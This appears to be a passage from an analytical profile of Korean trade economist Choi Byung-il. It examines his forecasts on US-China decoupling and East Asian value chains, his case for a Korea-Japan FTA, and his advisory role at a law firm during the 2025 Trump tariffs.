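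His third example is Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In May 2019 the American government barred the company from buying American technology, then granted a 90-day reprieve and extended it three times. The 1997 telecommunications agreement had been neutral between technologies, but governments were now judging equipment by its maker's nationality.

Choi drew another comparison from his years as a negotiator. Under the old order, he wrote, there was "a firewall between trade and security", so allies could quarrel over trade without putting their defence at risk. One of his examples is Korea's refusal to give in to American threats of retaliation in the 1990s telecommunications dispute. He does not ask whether Seoul would have held out as long against a president who linked trade to defence.

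Near the end he concedes that the Huawei reprieves complicate his theory. American suppliers opposed a complete ban, and the government seems to have compromised with them. So companies with a stake in a technology can influence a government's ideology, but his model treats ideology as given from outside. He leaves this for later research.

### Three futures for the value chain

Choi expected the American hard line to outlast Trump because both parties supported it. The "Phase 1" agreement of January 2020, in which China promised large purchases of American goods, did not change his mind, since it left out subsidies, state-owned enterprises and cyber theft. He described three possible outcomes:

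- **Status quo.** China reforms its state-led economy, or accepts a second agreement that covers the missing issues and has binding enforcement. He rated the chance of either as very slim.
- **Fragmentation.** Technology companies, especially American ones, reduce their business in China or leave, while some East Asian companies stay or even expand. The chain splits into one sphere around the United States and another around China. In the extreme case the two form closed blocs and other countries have to choose between them.
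- **New GVC.** China turns from investment to consumption and replaces the United States as the final buyer of Asian exports, so that the chain becomes regional, like those of Europe and North America. Choi thought foreign companies would hesitate to rely on China for as long as the party, the government and the market remained so closely connected.

He gives no probabilities, but his doubts about the alternatives imply that he considers fragmentation the most likely outcome. He describes Korea as having a great deal to lose, because it depends on both powers and might have to choose between them, but he does not say what it should do.

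He was right that the hard line would survive a change of president, and no second agreement followed. Early evidence on value chains was less favourable to him. *The Reorganization of Global Value Chains in East Asia* (2020), published in the same journal nine months after his paper, used input-output data, which trace what industries in different countries buy from one another. It found that companies had been dividing production among fewer places since 2011, but for structural reasons and not because trade had become more expensive. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea, reported in *Global Value Chains in the Post-Pandemic "New Normal"* (2021) that some companies had moved but there was no evidence yet of a wholesale transfer away from China. Neither finding refutes a forecast about the longer run, but both count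 against his statement that the chain was already "on the verge of being dismantled" in early 2020.

### The Korea Foundation for Advanced Studies

In August 2020 the Korea Foundation for Advanced Studies (KFAS) announced Choi as its next secretary general. A former chairman of SK Group, one of Korea's largest conglomerates, had established the foundation, and the group's current chairman headed it. *Professor Choi Byung-il of Ewha Womans University Appointed Secretary General* (Kim, 2020) reports that more than 780 people had by then earned PhDs on the foundation's scholarships for study abroad. Choi had held one of these scholarships himself. KFAS had also supported visits and research by more than 1,000 scholars from 18 Asian countries and had held large academic conferences in Beijing and Shanghai since 2004.

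A few months after writing that faith in trade between different political systems was fading, Choi took charge of a foundation that promoted academic exchange with China. The post brought him close to a conglomerate again, as KERI had. That conglomerate, SK, makes memory chips and car batteries, two of the industries most exposed to the rivalry he was writing about.

He co-wrote *Politics of East Asian Free Trade Agreements* (2021), a book on the differences between Korean and Japanese trade policy. His election to the Swedish engineering academy in 2023 made him the first Korean economist among its international fellows, according to Bae, Kim & Lee. In 2024 he left KFAS and retired as a professor at Ewha's Graduate School of International Studies, where he has been professor emeritus since.

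### Japan before China

In May 2024 the leaders of Korea, Japan and China held their first three-way summit in five years and promised to speed up talks on a trilateral FTA, which had achieved little since they began in 2012. In June, Choi argued in the newspaper column *Push for a Korea-Japan FTA first* that Korea should negotiate with Japan alone before returning to the three-way talks.

Choi began with the summit's promise to support an open trading system centred on the WTO, a promise he thought unrealistic. The United States, the EU and Japan had condemned China's industrial subsidies and were now paying their own to attract semiconductor factories. Choi called this a double standard but said that denouncing it would change nothing. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had started production in Japan and was building plants in Arizona, although Choi considered the United States a poor location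 because of wages, energy prices and transport. A government could still complain to the WTO about such subsidies, but the Appellate Body could not hear an appeal.

Choi regarded Korea's existing FTA with China as a warning. He wrote that Korean officials had given up on a comprehensive agreement because they feared farmers' reaction. They then grew impatient and signed a deal on goods, leaving services and investment, where Korea was stronger, for a second round. Ten years later that round was still unresolved. The law firm's list of his past work includes representing the government in an effort to speed up those negotiations. The agreement had not protected Korea from retaliation either. After Seoul deployed THAAD, an American missile defence system, China stopped group tours to Korea, and Korean entertainment suffered in China as well.

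Choi concluded that heavy dependence on one country invites pressure. He recalled that Beijing had once cut off rare earth exports to Japan during a territorial dispute. Japan was the only major trading partner with which Korea had no bilateral FTA, and an attempt to negotiate one had gone nowhere for twenty years. He thought an agreement between Korea and Japan, both democracies with market economies, would give them "strategic space" and might later build momentum for a deal that included China. He still regarded the CPTPP, which Korea had not joined, as crucial.

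The argument is persuasive about China but less so about Japan. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan restricted exports to Korea of materials that Korean chipmakers needed. Choi does not mention this, though it is the kind of weaponised trade he attributes to China. It shows that a shared political system does not rule out such measures. An FTA might discourage them, but Korea's agreement with China did not. He also leaves out Japanese competition in cars and machinery, as well as the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which already lowers some tariffs between Korea and Japan.

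### The tariffs of 2025 and the law firm

Choi's book *Trump Again* came out in January 2025, the month Trump returned to office, from the same publisher as his 2019 book. That year he joined Bae, Kim & Lee, where he is a senior adviser. The firm set up its Trade Strategy Innovation Hub in March with Choi as director, though NordTalks gives his title as "president".

Korean law firms were competing for trade specialists at the time. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Thanks to Trump, moving to law firms after retirement* (2025) that companies wanted people who understood tariffs, export controls and subsidies from experience. A rival firm, Yulchon, had opened a "Trump 2.0 Response Center", and former trade minister Yoo Myung-hee was advising Kim & Chang while serving on the board of Samsung Electronics.

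On 22 April Choi gave the first lecture at a seminar on the tariffs, which drew more than 100 people from over 80 organisations, according to *Bae, Kim & Lee LLC Holds Seminar on 'Trump Tariff War Strategies'* (2025). The article lists the speakers but doesn't quote any of them. In October the firm opened a separate centre for export controls and protected technologies, with more than 60 specialists. Choi appears as an adviser in the group photograph with *A Team of 60 Experts in International Disputes, Criminal Law, and More* (2025), but the centre's director, Hwang Ho-seong, spoke for it.

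The hub advises clients on subjects including semiconductors, AI, batteries and rare earths. In *Trade Strategy Innovation Hub (TSI Hub)*, the firm says that power is replacing rules in trade disputes and that economics and security are no longer separate. This view resembles the one in Choi's 2020 paper, but the firm published it as its own position. Choi's own remarks on semiconductors and AI are in the paper and the column. In 2020 he wrote that China was already the front runner in AI, 5G and big data, without giving figures. He does not discuss AI safety or governance in any of these texts.

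Meanwhile the American threat to Korean cars had become real. In November 2025, after ten months of negotiation, Washington agreed to cap its tariff on them at 15 percent. In return Korea promised $200 billion for projects the United States would designate and $150 billion for American shipbuilding, according to *In Trump's tariff world, South Korea learns cost of compromise* by Lee Hak-no, an emeritus professor at Dongguk University. The US Supreme Court later ruled Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs illegal. According to *Korea to retain 15% tariff cap under new US tariff proposal* (Jie 2026), his administration proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners on 25 November 2026, citing industrial overcapacity. Korea would keep its 15 percent cap.

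In 2024 Choi wrote that Korea's agreement with China "was of no use" once Beijing decided to retaliate. By 2026 Koreans could say something similar about the KORUS FTA, at least about its abolition of the American tariff on Korean cars. This weakens the case for choosing trade partners by their political systems.

Koreans disagree about what to do next. The newspaper's *How Will Trump-Style Tariffs Play Out?* (2025) presents one view, that Seoul should not adopt the American perspective too quickly. On this view, if the EU and Japan do not copy Trump's reciprocity, the United States has left globalisation and the others can carry on, which is close to Choi's phrase of 2018.

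Lee Hye-jeong of Chung-Ang University goes further in questioning the alliance. In *'모범동맹'의 딜레마 혹은 망상* ("The dilemma, or delusion, of the 'model ally'") (이혜정, 2026), Lee writes that Trump is breaking up the existing order, including alliances, while successive Korean governments still pursue a comprehensive strategic alliance with Washington. President Lee Jae-myung had promised to correct the previous government's one-sided reliance on the United States. But his government accepted an American demand to raise defence spending to 3.5 percent of GDP and earned a reputation as a model ally, even as it hoped to gain diplomatic autonomy and fully restore relations with China.

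In the column, Choi named the United States among the powers destroying the trading system, and he does not ask Korea to follow Washington in everything. But he had written in 2020 that China's "continuing emboldened provocation" caused the change in American policy, and he sought safety for Korea in closer ties with another American ally. Lee Hye-jeong sees a danger in the alliance policy itself, which assumes that the United States still honours the old arrangements.
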